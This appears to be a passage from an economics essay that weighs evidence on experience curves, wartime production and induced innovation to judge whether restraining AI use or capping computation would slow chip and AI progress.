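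The test on 34 industries is weaker evidence about learning. Retailing and trucking each cover many products and firms, whereas Wright described aeroplane manufacturing. Nordhaus prefers industry data because the government measures output and prices carefully, but careful measurement cannot separate the effect of output from that of time when the two have risen together for 60 years. His results show that such data cannot reveal how much learning there is, but they do not rule it out. In the car plant that Levitt and colleagues studied, defects fell as more cars were built, even after the researchers allowed for the passage of time.

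Both causes may well operate at once. Pueyo (2019), in *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation*, follows later work by Nordhaus in multiplying the two laws together:

c(t) = a × Z^(−b) × e^(−ht)

Here a is a constant. Pueyo cites Nordhaus's estimate from American data that h is typically about 1 per cent a year. At that rate, five years without production would lower costs by only about 5 per cent, which would leave a very small overhang. But the estimate is for typical American industries, and the cost of memory chips fell by 36 per cent a year in Lafond's data. An average across the economy cannot show how much of that fall would have happened if production had not grown.

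### Progress before sales

Studies of technologies that nobody was yet selling avoid part of this statistical problem, because commercial production cannot have caused their improvement. *Rapid improvements with no commercial production* (Funk and Magee, 2015) examines 13 technologies whose cost and performance improved significantly before anyone produced them commercially.

They attribute the gains to deliberate research and development, in which researchers created new materials, changed how things were made, and shrank the features of devices. Funk later gave most of the credit to new materials. In *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he explains that these materials made better use of the physical effects each technology depends on, and that advances in science helped engineers find better designs.

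Engineers presumably learned from making samples and prototypes, but they did not need to make thousands of units for customers. A laboratory could continue this kind of work during a ban on sales if somebody paid for it and the rules allowed it.

The study is limited as evidence about the effects of restraining AI use. Funk and Magee chose technologies that had improved, so their 13 cases cannot show how often a technology without sales stagnates. A new technology may also have easy gains left that a mature one has used up. The researchers who made these improvements had no customers yet, but their work may have depended on their employers' expectation that a market would open.

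In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016) tested whether performance in a broader sample of 28 areas of technology improved steadily over time, and whether it rose in step with the number of patents in each area. They measured fit by r², which runs from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. Steady improvement over time fitted all 28 areas with an r² above 0.7, but the relationship with patents was poor in nine of them, with an r² below 0.5.

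In an earlier version of the study, Magee and colleagues found that Sahal's identity gave poor estimates where the number of patents did not grow exponentially, although performance still followed its time trend. These areas come close to the cases missing from the forecasting tests, because the measure of effort left its trend while progress continued steadily. The researchers concluded that the time trend better describes long-term change across many designs, and that experience curves may suit a single design in a given factory.

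But patents do not measure production, and the researchers had production and revenue figures for only one of the 28 areas, integrated circuits. Sales in the others might have been growing steadily while patenting was not. Patents are also an imperfect measure of research, because companies keep some discoveries secret and differ in how readily they apply for patents. The study still shows that a technology's rate of improvement can be much steadier than the patenting in its own field.

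One possible reason is spillovers, which are improvements in one product that come from work on another, or from work by another firm or country. If many industries contribute to a technology, a slow year in its own field may make little difference to its progress. The effect of restraining AI would then depend partly on whether those other industries kept their customers. Makers of graphics chips, for example, long sold to video gamers.

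### What "exogenous" includes

This evidence seems to favour the overhang objection, but much of it depends on an unusually broad use of the word "exogenous". In his model, Nordhaus applies it to every source of falling costs except the experience curve, including research and development, economies of scale, spillovers from outside the industry and fundamental inventions. Several of these could shrink if a restraint reduced sales.

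In a later summary of the same argument, Nordhaus (2011) also defines exogenous technological change more narrowly, as progress that science and technology determine and that prices, taxes and regulation do not affect. If a company pays for research because it expects to sell a million chips, the resulting progress is endogenous under this definition, but in the model it counts as part of h, the exogenous rate. Savings from scale also count as part of h, although a halt in production would suspend them.

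This can reverse the lesson of Nordhaus's example. Suppose that, in the industry where nobody learns from production and cost falls by 1 per cent a year, three quarters of that fall comes from research that companies pay for out of current sales, and the rest from discoveries elsewhere. If sales stopped, companies would end the research and cost would fall by only 0.25 per cent a year. An experience curve would wrongly attribute the original fall to learning from production, but its prediction that cost stops falling when production stops would be nearly correct.

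Some researchers believe that experience curves often work this way. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen, whom Lafond and colleagues cite, studied a large producer of speciality chemicals. They argued that the company's costs fell as it gained experience because past production shaped what it expected to sell, and those expectations determined how much it was worth spending on research.

Nordhaus accepts that research responds to the economy. In his 2011 summary, he calls it a shortcoming that most economic models leave this response out, and says that its size is a major open question for climate policy. He distinguishes models in which progress depends on what society invests in knowledge, an approach he associates with the economist Paul Romer, from those in which it depends on cumulative production, which is the approach he criticizes.

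A time trend is open to a similar reply. Nagy and colleagues describe it as the hypothesis that progress is inexorable, depending on time and not on things people control, such as research. But costs can fall steadily for decades because companies spend steadily more on research, which they may be able to afford only because their markets keep growing. We therefore can't tell from the past trend alone what would happen if the spending stopped.

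Given this reply, restraining AI use could still slow progress by a large amount, but the experience curve is not evidence that it would. Showing that less use of AI means slower progress in chips requires evidence that chip research or production responds to AI sales. A good fit between falling costs and growing production is not enough, because the fit would look the same if AI sales had no influence.

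Technologies that improved before they had customers also remain a problem for defenders of restraint. Somebody funded that research without revenue from the product, and governments or companies with other income could do the same during a restraint. Defenders can reply that expected sales motivated the research, but companies with that motive might continue it through a short restraint, so the reply is strongest for long or open-ended restraints.

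The 13 technologies show that a product can improve without sales of its own, but it may improve more slowly than it would with them. Estimating the difference requires cases in which production rose or fell sharply for reasons unrelated to the product's cost, such as a government ordering weapons for a war.

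## What happened when demand changed for outside reasons

An army that loses tanks in battle orders more of them whether or not they have become cheaper. Economists call a sudden change in orders a demand shock. When the shock is unrelated to the product's own cost, researchers can use it to estimate how much production lowers costs, because it removes two problems that make ordinary experience curves unreliable.

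Wartime planners buy whatever the war requires regardless of price, so lower prices don't lead to higher sales as they do in Nordhaus's model. War orders also surge, level off and collapse, so experience grows quickly in some years and hardly at all in others, instead of rising steadily with time.

Suppose a factory has made 1,000 units, and its cost falls by 10 per cent with each doubling of cumulative production and by another 5 per cent a year for unrelated reasons. If cumulative production doubles every year, cost falls by 14.5 per cent every year, and a researcher cannot tell how much of the fall comes from experience and how much from time. But suppose war breaks out, and the factory makes 3,000 units in the first year, 4,000 in the second and 800 in the third. Cumulative production doubles twice in the first year, doubles once in the second and rises by a tenth in the third. Cost therefore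 falls by 23 per cent, 14.5 per cent and 6 per cent, and only one combination of experience and time fits all three figures.

### American production in the Second World War

*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) applied this reasoning to the United States in the Second World War. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and American factories made about two thirds of the equipment that both sides produced. Orders kept changing with military strategy. In March 1942 the War Production Board listed three criteria for placing contracts, starting with speed of delivery. The list left out price, which had been among 12 criteria on an earlier list.

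Cost still had some influence on demand. The armed forces may have favoured the cheaper of two similar aircraft, and a firm that performed well could expect more orders. But most manufacturers were working close to full capacity, so the government had little chance to pick the most efficient firms.

The researchers assembled three sets of data:

- Monthly figures for the hours of labour needed per unit, in 152 series. Of these, 124 cover aircraft, mostly a particular model at a particular plant, five cover ships, and 23 cover products made by Ford, mainly motor vehicles.
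- The unit costs of 523 military products, with one figure from early in the war and one from late in it. The costs come from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives.
- Monthly indices of the prices in War Department contracts, for the department as a whole and for its branches.

The researchers also needed to know how much experience manufacturers had before the war. For the data on product costs and contract prices, they estimated it by category. American firms had built about 60,000 planes before the war and built about 300,000 during it, so the researchers assumed that each aircraft model started with experience equal to a fifth of its wartime output. For the P-61 Black Widow, a fighter of which 680 were built, that was 136 planes.

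Their main equation combines Wright's law with a time trend and adds current output:

Δlog c = α + β × Δlog Z + γ × Δlog Q

Δlog is the monthly change in a quantity's logarithm, which is close to its percentage change. As before, c is cost and Z is cumulative production, while Q is the current month's output. The coefficient β measures the effect of experience, and γ measures the effect of scale. The constant α measures the time trend, which is the change in cost that would occur even if neither Z nor Q changed. Each of the 523 products had only two cost figures, so the researchers compared the changes between the two dates and allowed for the number of months between them.

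Current output made almost no difference once they had allowed for experience and time. The table gives the results without it.

| Data | Average fall in cost per month | Fall per doubling of experience | Fall per month credited to time | Share of the decline credited to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 6.6% | 14% | 2.2% | 33% |
| Product costs | 0.8% | 4% | 0.4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 7% | 0.4% | 54% |

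Lafond and colleagues concluded that experience and the time trend contributed roughly equally. Their published article, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), still describes the two as important "in roughly similar proportions".

Labour hours fell far faster than total costs. Most of the labour data came from the aircraft industry, which was improving unusually quickly, and new machinery may have reduced labour hours more than it reduced total costs.

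### The armoured car

Ford began making the M-20 armoured car in May 1943. Monthly output reached 400 that September, dropped sharply by the following spring and never returned to that level. But the labour needed for each car fell more or less continuously until the records end in June 1945.

If the savings had come from high current output, labour per car should have risen when output dropped, but it did not. The M-20 is therefore good evidence against economies of scale. It does not separate experience from time, because both continued to increase. Ford could have built at most 2,000 of the cars by the end of September 1943 and built 3,773 in all, so its cumulative production at least nearly doubled after the peak. Wright's law and a time trend would both have predicted a further fall in cost. They would also both predict a further fall for chips if a restraint on AI reduced orders without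 ending them.

### How firm the split is

The roughly equal split in the table is less certain than it appears. In an online appendix to the published article, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2021) repeated their calculations under different assumptions. Experience lowered labour hours in every version, though in one the effect was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The time trend varied much more. When they used the previous month's experience instead of the current month's, time accounted for 3.6 per cent a month, or about 55 per cent of the decline. When they compared levels of cost instead of monthly changes, time accounted for only 0.4 per cent a month, or about 6 per cent. In two other versions, labour hours rose slightly with time.

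Allowing for forgetting also increases the share of the decline attributed to time. In the version that best fitted the labour data, only about 32 per cent of experience remained after a year, and time's share rose from 33 to 46 per cent.

The contract prices are the weakest of the three datasets. The main calculation uses only seven series, and neither experience nor time has a statistically significant effect. When Lafond and colleagues let each series have its own time trend, the estimated effect of experience, β, changed from −0.106 to 0.004. The standard error was 0.083, so the new estimate is consistent with both no effect and the original figure.

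The results also depend on the researchers' guesses about pre-war experience. If the true amounts were 20 times smaller than they assumed, time would account for the entire fall in contract prices. An error by a factor of two would change little, and the researchers think it highly unlikely that their estimates are systematically wrong by more than a factor of five.

Products varied widely around these averages. Contract prices fell in almost every branch of the War Department, but they rose in the Quartermaster service, which bought clothing and other common goods that manufacturers had been producing for a long time. Lafond and colleagues left the service out of their main calculation for that reason. They also report that a 1945 study by Searle found that the rate of improvement in shipbuilding varied more between yards than between types of ship in the same yard, which suggests that good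 management mattered. An average over hundreds of wartime products is therefore a poor guide to any one industry, and the researchers advise governments to check a product's own history before trying to cut its cost by stimulating demand.

The designs of wartime products also changed unusually little, because the government wanted mass production. AI chips improve largely through new designs, so the wartime data provide little evidence about how experience with one generation helps a firm develop the next.

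### What the time trend contains

The share of progress credited to time probably includes effects of the wartime mobilisation itself, so some of it might not have happened without the extra orders. A trend of 2.2 per cent a month would cut labour hours by about 23 per cent a year, while Nordhaus put exogenous progress in typical American industries at about 1 per cent a year. The first figure measures labour hours and the second total costs, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

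The regression attributes an improvement to time if it affects all products and does not follow the output of any one of them. A new network of parts suppliers could have helped every aircraft plant, including those that had built few planes. Federal spending on research also grew very fast during the war. The regression might treat the gains from either as exogenous, even though neither would have existed on that scale without the war.

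Lafond and colleagues had no monthly figures for research on each product, so they could not measure its effect. They expect that leaving it out exaggerated the effects of both time and experience, although much military research aimed to make weapons better rather than cheaper, which would bias the estimates the other way. They also tested whether total war production affected the cost of individual products, but the results differed across datasets.

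Time trends have been similarly hard to interpret in studies of peacetime industries. Bahk and Gort (1993), whom Lafond and colleagues cite, found that the effect of calendar time in new plants disappeared, or even reversed, once they accounted for how modern the plants' equipment was. The apparent industry-wide progress may have been built into machines that each plant had to buy. In renewable energy, Papineau (2006) found that adding a time trend greatly reduced the apparent effect of experience. Söderholm and Sundqvist (2007) found the same in some of their calculations, but when they added research spending, the time trend tended to absorb the effect of that spending and the estimate for experience stayed fairly stable.

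If AI were restrained, how much of the trend continued would therefore depend on whether the chip industry's suppliers, toolmakers and research programmes kept enough other customers.

### New machines and the Liberty ships

Between December 1941 and December 1944, American shipyards built more than 2,400 cargo vessels called Liberty ships, which became a standard example of learning by doing. The labour needed to build each ship fell greatly, and Rapping (1965) attributed this to what workers and organisations had learned from production.

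Thompson collected better data on the shipyards' equipment. According to Lafond and colleagues, his 2001 study showed that earlier researchers had greatly overestimated learning by doing. Labour productivity had risen mostly because the yards had more capital for each worker. A yard that buys cranes and welding equipment while building its first hundred ships will need fewer hours of labour for the next hundred, even if nobody has learned anything.

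This weakens the largest wartime estimate of learning, the fall of 14 per cent per doubling in the labour data, because those data count hours of work but not machines. The data on product costs and contract prices are less affected because they also reflect spending on capital, and they show much smaller effects of experience.

Thompson's finding only partly helps the overhang objection. Capital lowered the cost of ships without much learning, but the yards would have bought less of it without orders for ships. A restraint would leave chip makers with the equipment they already own but give them less reason to buy more. After the restraint ended, a company could quickly buy the missing equipment if its suppliers still had the capacity to make it, but it could gain the missing experience only by making chips.

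### Plants with more orders than they could meet

*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) uses American aircraft plants to test whether demand makes factories more productive. The armed forces tended to send orders to plants they expected to deliver quickly, so a plant might have received more orders because it was improving. Ilzetzki found signs of this in the usual learning regressions, where productivity was already changing before the extra orders arrived.

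Ilzetzki therefore used an instrument, which is a variable that affects a plant's orders and should affect its productivity only through those orders. For a plant that made bombers, the instrument was the number of bombers that all other plants in the country built each month. Whether the country needed more bombers or more fighters depended on military strategy and very little on the efficiency of any single plant. When bomber production rose at the other plants, he could therefore attribute the rise in this plant's orders to the war.

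The data cover 61 plants and 83 aircraft models, with some models made at several plants. Each month the plants reported how many hours of labour had gone into the last plane they delivered. Ilzetzki used these reports to estimate total factor productivity, the amount a plant produces from a given combination of labour and capital. He adjusted the estimates for how intensively each plant used its capital.

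Each additional 1 per cent of demand raised productivity by about a third of 1 per cent in the average plant. In the year after a rise in demand, productivity grew 60 to 100 per cent more in plants that had started the war with little spare capacity than in plants with capacity to spare. The pattern was similar when tightness was measured by weekly hours per worker, local wages or official classifications of labour shortages.

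Ilzetzki calls this effect "learning by necessity". A plant with idle machines can meet new orders by running them for longer. A plant that already runs several shifts finds each extra plane much more expensive to build by its existing methods, so it gains more from finding better ones. The plants under pressure changed in several ways:

- They were more likely to replace custom, nearly handmade production with production lines and interchangeable parts, though Ilzetzki calls his evidence for this suggestive.
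- They moved about 10 per cent of their production hours to outside suppliers within six months of a rise in demand, whereas plants with spare capacity did not outsource more.
- Absenteeism rose less in plants where employees were already working long hours, which fits historical accounts of managers trying harder to keep their workers.

Among the plants with the highest wartime output, those that had been short of capacity also took out more patents in the decade after the war.

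The evidence for the average gain is statistically stronger than the evidence for a difference between busy and less busy plants. In the appendix to the published version, Ilzetzki (2024) reports how strongly his instrument predicts orders, using a statistic that economists often want to be at least 10. It is between 24 and 30 for the average effect, between 12 and 17 for the comparisons based on labour shortages, and only 3 for a version that compares plants by capacity and allows for their age. His measure of capital is also crude because it relies on floor space. A plant that installed better machines in an existing building could therefore appear to have become more productive without any extra capital. Thompson found the same error in the work on Liberty ships.

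If demand raises productivity mainly when factories are full, a restraint on AI use could slow progress before it had much effect on cumulative production. Once orders fell enough to leave manufacturers some spare capacity, they would immediately be under less pressure to find better methods, though they would keep using the methods they had already adopted. A restraint that reduced orders but left plants fully booked might have little effect on this kind of learning.

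### When orders fell

Most of these studies measure what happened when demand rose, and a fall in demand may not have an equal and opposite effect. For example, a plant that has learned to use a production line does not go back to building planes by hand when orders drop. There is less evidence on falling output, and it is mixed.

The B-17 bomber is the clearest case in which improvement stopped. Lafond and colleagues report that Mishina (1999) studied Boeing's Seattle plant and allowed for changes in its equipment. Productivity stopped growing when the plant scaled down production, even though cumulative production was still rising, and Mishina rejected cumulative production as the source of the earlier gains. A design change probably didn't cause the halt, since the B-17 had changed little after the first 134 planes.

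The M-20 kept improving in similar circumstances, and Lafond and colleagues say that Mishina's result does not hold across their wider data. One possible reason is that Ford's output peaked only four months after production began, when engineers may still have had many easy savings to find, whereas Seattle had been building B-17s since before 1940. Ilzetzki's account suggests another reason, which is that a plant struggling to meet its orders would have less need to improve once they fell. Neither explanation has been tested on these two products. Both the plane and the car also remained in production, so these cases cannot show what a complete stop would do.

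Demand for many weapons disappeared almost entirely in 1945. *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field, 2025) argues that most wartime learning then lost its value, because it applied to particular products that the country had stopped making. Field calculates that total factor productivity in American manufacturing fell by 1.4 per cent a year between 1941 and 1948, after rising by 3.05 per cent a year between 1929 and 1941. He names the economist Robert Gordon among the sceptics of this view.

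Field's argument is compatible with falling costs for individual weapons. In his example, a factory switches from the B-24 bomber to the B-29, which cost about three times as much on average. The cost of each model falls while the factory makes it, but the B-29 starts at a much higher cost, though part of the difference may be inflation. Mobilisation also caused shortages and hoarding, which disrupted production elsewhere. Large orders for one group of products can therefore lower their costs while holding back the rest of manufacturing. If restraining AI freed engineers and factory space for other kinds of chip, those chips might improve faster, and some of the improvements might later be useful for AI.

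The years before the war offer some support for critics of a pause. Demand collapsed across the economy during the Great Depression, yet manufacturing productivity rose quickly from 1929 to 1941. Field's figure does not show how much of the gain came during the slump rather than the recovery. Manufacturers also remained free to develop and sell new products throughout, which a restraint on AI might forbid.

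## Induced innovation: how markets and scarcity steer research

Induced innovation can affect progress before a factory has made anything, because companies choose research projects partly by what they expect to sell. A restraint on AI can slow learning by doing but not speed it up, whereas it could either slow research or speed it up. Companies might do less research because they expect fewer sales, or they might work harder to get more out of whatever the restraint made scarce.

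### From wages to markets

The British economist John Hicks proposed the idea in *The Theory of Wages* in 1932. He argued that when one factor of production, such as labour, becomes more expensive relative to the others, inventors look for ways to use less of it.

It isn't obvious why higher wages should encourage labour-saving inventions. A firm wants to reduce its total costs, and a pound saved on machinery is worth as much as a pound saved on wages. A method that saves 10 per cent of a firm's labour is worth 10 per cent of its wage bill, so higher wages make that method more valuable only if the wage bill grows. If the firm responds to higher wages by employing far fewer people, its wage bill shrinks, and so does the reward for saving labour.

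In the 1960s, Charles Kennedy and other economists built Hicks's idea into models of economic growth. They assumed that an economy can have faster labour-saving progress if it accepts slower capital-saving progress, and that it ends up with the mix that cuts costs most. In 1973 Nordhaus objected that these models had no foundations because they left out who did the research and how it was funded. He also criticised the assumption that the trade-off stayed the same however long inventors had worked on one side of it.

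Jacob Schmookler had meanwhile drawn attention to sales. In *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966), he argued that invention is "largely an economic activity" pursued for gain (quoted in Acemoglu and Linn, *Market Size in Innovation*, 2004), and he titled two chapters "The amount of invention is governed by the extent of the market". The extent of a market depends on how many buyers there are and what they can pay. Acemoglu and Linn cite Michael Kremer's argument that companies do too little research on malaria because most people who catch it are poor.

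Hicks's and Schmookler's theories can imply opposite choices for an inventor. If a material becomes scarce, its high price is a reason to work on it, but fewer customers will be using it. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) combined both incentives in one model and answered the first part of Nordhaus's objection. In the model, companies pay a fixed cost to design a new machine, patent the design and recover the cost from sales. They choose the line of research they expect to be most profitable.

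### The market-size effect and the price effect

Suppose that one line of research improves machines that work with input A and another improves machines that work with input B. In the notation of Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, which applies the model to machines for American and Indian cotton, the relative profit from the two lines is:

V_A / V_B = (p_A / p_B)^(1/α) × (Z_A / Z_B)

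V is the value of a new machine design, meaning the profit its owner can expect over time. Z is the quantity of the input that producers use, p is the price of the goods they make from it, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the input contributes to production.

The ratio of quantities gives the market-size effect, because mills that spin more Indian cotton will buy more machines for it. The ratio of prices gives the price effect. If Indian cotton is scarce, cloth made from it is expensive, so a machine that produces more of that cloth is worth more.

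An increase in the supply of A enlarges the market for A's machines but lowers the price of A's goods. Which effect is stronger depends on how easily one input can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 2, a rise of 1 per cent in A's relative price makes producers cut their relative use of A by 2 per cent. Once the formula allows for the effect of supply on price, it becomes:

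V_A / V_B = k × (Z_A / Z_B)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Here k is constant as long as existing technology does not change. Suppose the supply of A halves while the supply of B stays the same. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1 and the relative return to research on A doubles. If σ is 2, the exponent is 0.5 and the relative return falls by 29 per cent. If σ is 1, the two effects cancel.

When producers can hardly do without a scarce input, its price rises steeply, and research on making the supply go further pays well. When they can easily switch to a substitute, they do, and research shifts to the substitute too.

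### Market size and new drugs

Schmookler found that sales and invention rose together, and concluded that sales were mostly the cause. But invention can also raise sales, because better products sell more. In 1979 David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg reviewed the studies that credited innovation to demand, and argued that they had never really measured demand. In economics, demand rises when buyers would buy more at the same price. The studies had often counted as demand any need that an invention met, or any growth in sales, even if sales grew because the invention had made the product cheaper.

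Acemoglu and Linn avoided this problem by using the ageing of the American population. They divided prescription drugs into 33 categories and used a household survey from the late 1990s to estimate how much of its income each age group spent on each category. Holding those shares fixed, they calculated how the market for each category would have changed between 1970 and 2000 as the number and incomes of people in each age group changed. As the baby boomers aged, the potential market shrank for drugs that mainly young people take and grew for drugs that middle-aged people take. New drugs could hardly have caused this shift, since they do not affect how many people were born decades earlier.

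For each 1 per cent increase in a category's potential market, American regulators approved about 3.8 per cent more new non-generic drugs. The increase was 3.5 per cent for drugs with an active ingredient not previously sold in the United States. The true response to market size is probably smaller, because actual drug use grew by about 4 per cent for every 1 per cent of growth in the potential market between 1980 and 2000. Measured by actual use, a market that grew by 1 per cent attracted roughly 1 per cent more new drugs.

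The result held up in many checks, including one that accounted for public research funding. But when Acemoglu and Linn left out antibiotics, the estimates were no longer statistically significant. The same happened when they let each major class of drugs follow its own trend, which made the estimates very imprecise.

They also cite a 2004 study in which Amy Finkelstein examined three policy changes that made vaccines more profitable. In one, Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, began paying for flu vaccination in 1993. Companies responded to the changes by starting significantly more clinical trials of new vaccines against the diseases concerned. A government can therefore influence research by changing what a product is likely to earn, and a restraint on AI would discourage research by lowering those earnings.

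Approvals of drugs with new ingredients responded most strongly to the size of the market at the time of approval or five years later. Since approval usually comes 10 to 15 years after the initial research, Acemoglu and Linn infer that drug companies' research responds to expected changes in market size 10 to 20 years in advance. But in their model, companies also have a reason not to start too early, because a rival will probably have improved on their product by the time there are many customers.

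If AI companies and their suppliers reasoned the same way, they would have little reason to cut research during a restraint shorter than the time it takes to develop a product. During a longer restraint with a fixed end date, they might cut research at first and resume it some years before sales were due to restart.

### Energy prices

Energy prices rose sharply in the 1970s and fell in the 1980s, which gave economists a way to test Hicks's version of the theory. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, compared energy prices with the share of American patents from 1970 to 1994 that covered energy technologies. He used the share so that he would not mistake a general rise in patenting for a response to higher energy prices. He also used citations between patents to estimate how useful existing knowledge was to inventors in each field.

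Higher energy prices led to more energy-saving innovation, but so did better existing knowledge, and both effects were strongly significant. Leaving out knowledge distorted the results. The state of the science could therefore limit how much innovation a restraint prompts, however large the reward. Popp later found in *They Don't Invent Them Like They Used To* that energy research had diminishing returns, both over time and within a single year. If a shortage doubled spending on one line of research, that research would produce less than twice as many useful inventions.

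Philippe Aghion and colleagues studied patents in the car industry. They counted only inventions that companies had patented at all three of the major patent offices, in Europe, Japan and the United States, which excludes most minor inventions. Companies facing higher fuel prices patented more clean technology, such as electric and hybrid cars, and less technology for petrol and diesel engines. Companies also tended to keep inventing in the kinds of technology they had already worked on. So if a restraint on AI redirected research, some of the change might outlast the restraint.

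Prices explain only part of the progress in energy efficiency. In *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*, Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1998) studied air conditioners and other home appliances. They attributed between a quarter and a half of the improvement in the average efficiency of new models over two decades to the rise in energy prices after 1973. Government efficiency standards also helped, and prices had a larger effect once manufacturers had to label their products' energy use. But a sizeable part of the improvement appeared to be independent of both prices and regulation.

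### The cotton shortage of the American Civil War

A cap on computation is more like a sudden shortage of an essential input than a gradual change in population. In 1860 the British cotton industry employed almost a tenth of manufacturing workers in England and Wales. It got 77 per cent of its raw cotton from the United States and 17 per cent from India. When the Civil War began in 1861, the Union navy blockaded the Southern ports. British output fell by as much as half, and hundreds of thousands of mill workers lost their jobs or worked shorter hours.

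Mills turned to Indian cotton, which was of lower quality and difficult to clean and prepare for spinning. It caused the most trouble in three kinds of machine: gins, which separate the fibres from the seeds; openers and scutchers, which loosen the fibres and remove dirt; and carding machines, which clean the fibres further. Hanlon used patent records to see how inventors responded, and found that patents for these machines rose sharply compared with those for other spinning technology.

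Simple improvements came in the first year of the war, and more advanced machines followed. Patenting peaked three years into the war and stayed high for one or two years after it ended. Dobson & Barlow, one of the largest makers of textile machinery, went through four gin designs in four years. Hanlon calculates that the amount of Indian cotton that mills wasted fell by 19 to 30 per cent between 1862 and 1868.

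The inventors mainly improved machines for the cotton that had become relatively plentiful, rather than looking for ways to use less American cotton, so the market-size effect was stronger than the price effect. In Acemoglu's model, this happens when σ is greater than 1, as it probably was for two kinds of cotton. Hanlon reports an earlier estimate of 1.96. His own estimates were above 5.5 but imprecise.

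The model also predicts that if σ is greater than 2, research on the more plentiful input can raise its usefulness so much that its relative price ends up higher than before. Indian cotton roughly followed this pattern. Its price relative to American cotton fell sharply at the start of the war, began to recover in late 1862, and then stayed at or above its pre-war level through 1874, although Indian cotton remained more plentiful. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more plentiful relative to American cotton, but each had supplied only about 3 per cent of imports before the war, too little to attract much research. Their relative prices stayed low while their relative supply was high.

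This is a reason to be cautious about the claim that a shortage of computation would make developers find ways to use less of it. If other inputs can largely replace computation, researchers might concentrate on those instead, for example by getting more from expert knowledge or carefully chosen data. The cotton case also shows that research can increase in an industry whose output has collapsed. But everyone could see that mill owners still wanted cotton and people still wanted cloth. If the government had banned the sale of cotton cloth, inventors would have had little reason to develop a better gin.

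### More research or different research?

Most of these studies compare one line of research with another, so they can show that demand attracts research to a field but not that it increases total research. Researchers who move into heart drugs, for example, may have left antibiotics.

Acemoglu and Linn's main calculation controls for anything that raises or lowers approvals in every category at once, so it measures only how research is divided between categories. When they removed that control, the increase in new drugs for each 1 per cent increase in potential market size fell from 3.8 to 0.22 per cent. For drugs with new ingredients, it fell from 3.5 to 0.41 per cent. They caution that other changes over the 30 years probably account for part of the difference. Even so, the evidence that a larger market increases total drug research is much weaker than the evidence that it redirects research.

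Air conditioners followed a similar pattern. According to Acemoglu and Linn, Newell and colleagues found that the typical model sold by Sears, an American retailer, became much cheaper between 1960 and 1980 but hardly more efficient. Between 1980 and 1990 it became much more efficient, while its cost changed little. Manufacturers seem to have given up progress on cost for progress on efficiency. Newell and colleagues concluded that energy prices affected the direction of innovation for some products but not its overall rate.

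The supply of researchers partly determines how far the total can change. Dugoua and Gerarden's *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition* studied how individual inventors responded to changes in the price of natural gas. Most of the extra patents for clean electricity came from inventors already working in the field. New inventors accounted for a smaller share of the extra patents than they usually do of clean electricity patents. If AI is similar, a shortage of computation would mainly affect the work of people who already know how to make models more efficient. This fits Stein-Perlman's doubt that research staff can easily switch from scaling up to inventing algorithms.

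The distinction between the total amount of research and its direction matters differently for AI restraint than for drugs, because restraint could slow AI progress without reducing total research in the economy. If chip designers moved to medical equipment, for example, the chips that AI uses would improve more slowly. Evidence that research gets redirected therefore supports defenders of restraint when the whole AI market shrinks, but it supports critics when a restraint makes one AI input scarce, because researchers may then move from other parts of AI to improving that input.

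Scarcity can also directly affect the total amount of innovation. In a later paper, *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, Acemoglu showed that a shortage of workers encourages technological advances if new technology lowers the value of an additional worker, and discourages them if it raises that value. A robot that replaces warehouse staff is an example of the first kind, and a tool that makes each carpenter more productive may be an example of the second. By the same reasoning, the effect of a cap on computation would depend on whether a new technique makes extra computation more or less useful to a developer. A method that gets the same results from a small model might be worth more when computation is scarce, while one that helps only in very large training runs would be worth less.

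### Two opposite predictions for a restraint

The theory predicts that a restraint on AI lowers the return to research on every input if it shrinks the market for AI. It also predicts that a cap on computation can raise the return to research on ways to use less of it, because the cap makes computation scarce. Many restraints would have some of both effects, so it helps to calculate them together.

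Suppose a new technique saves a small fraction s of the computation that developers use. Its value to them over a given period is:

Value = s × q × w

The wage-bill argument also applies to computation, with q as the amount developers use and w as what one more unit would be worth to them. Under a cap, w can be far above the price of renting a chip, because developers cannot use more no matter how much they would pay.

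If customers stop buying AI services, developers want less computation at any given price. Both q and w fall, and the technique loses value. If a cap cuts q while customers want AI as much as before, w rises. The outcome then depends on η, the percentage by which developers would reduce their use of computation if its price rose by 1 per cent. Let M be the value of AI's output relative to its level without a restraint, and assume that what developers would pay for a given amount of computation changes in proportion to M. If q is also measured relative to its level without a restraint, then the return to compute-saving research changes by a factor of:

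M × q^((η − 1)/η)

The exponent has the same form as in Acemoglu's model, with η in place of σ. The table shows the result for a cap that halves the computation developers use. A value of 1 means the cap does not change the return.

| How developers respond to price | Value of AI output unchanged | Value down by a quarter | Value down by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly (η = 0.5) | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
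| In proportion (η = 1) | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Strongly (η = 2) | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.35 |

A cap on computation raises the return to compute-saving research only if developers find it hard to replace computation with anything else and the market for AI holds up. If η is 0.5, halving computation doubles that return, so it would fall below its uncapped level only if the market lost more than half its value. If η is 1 or more, a cap never raises the return, and any loss of customers lowers it.

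These values of η are only illustrations, and none of the studies of drugs, energy or cotton shows which is right for AI. The right value may also change over time. In the first months of a cap, developers would have few alternatives and might value extra computation very highly. Over several years they could find more substitutes, which would raise η and weaken the incentive.

The cap must also be lower than the amount of computation developers had planned to use, or w would not change. If a government banned the sale of AI services without limiting computation, data centres would have spare chips, and saving computation would be worth little more than the electricity it saved. Only the market-size effect would then operate.

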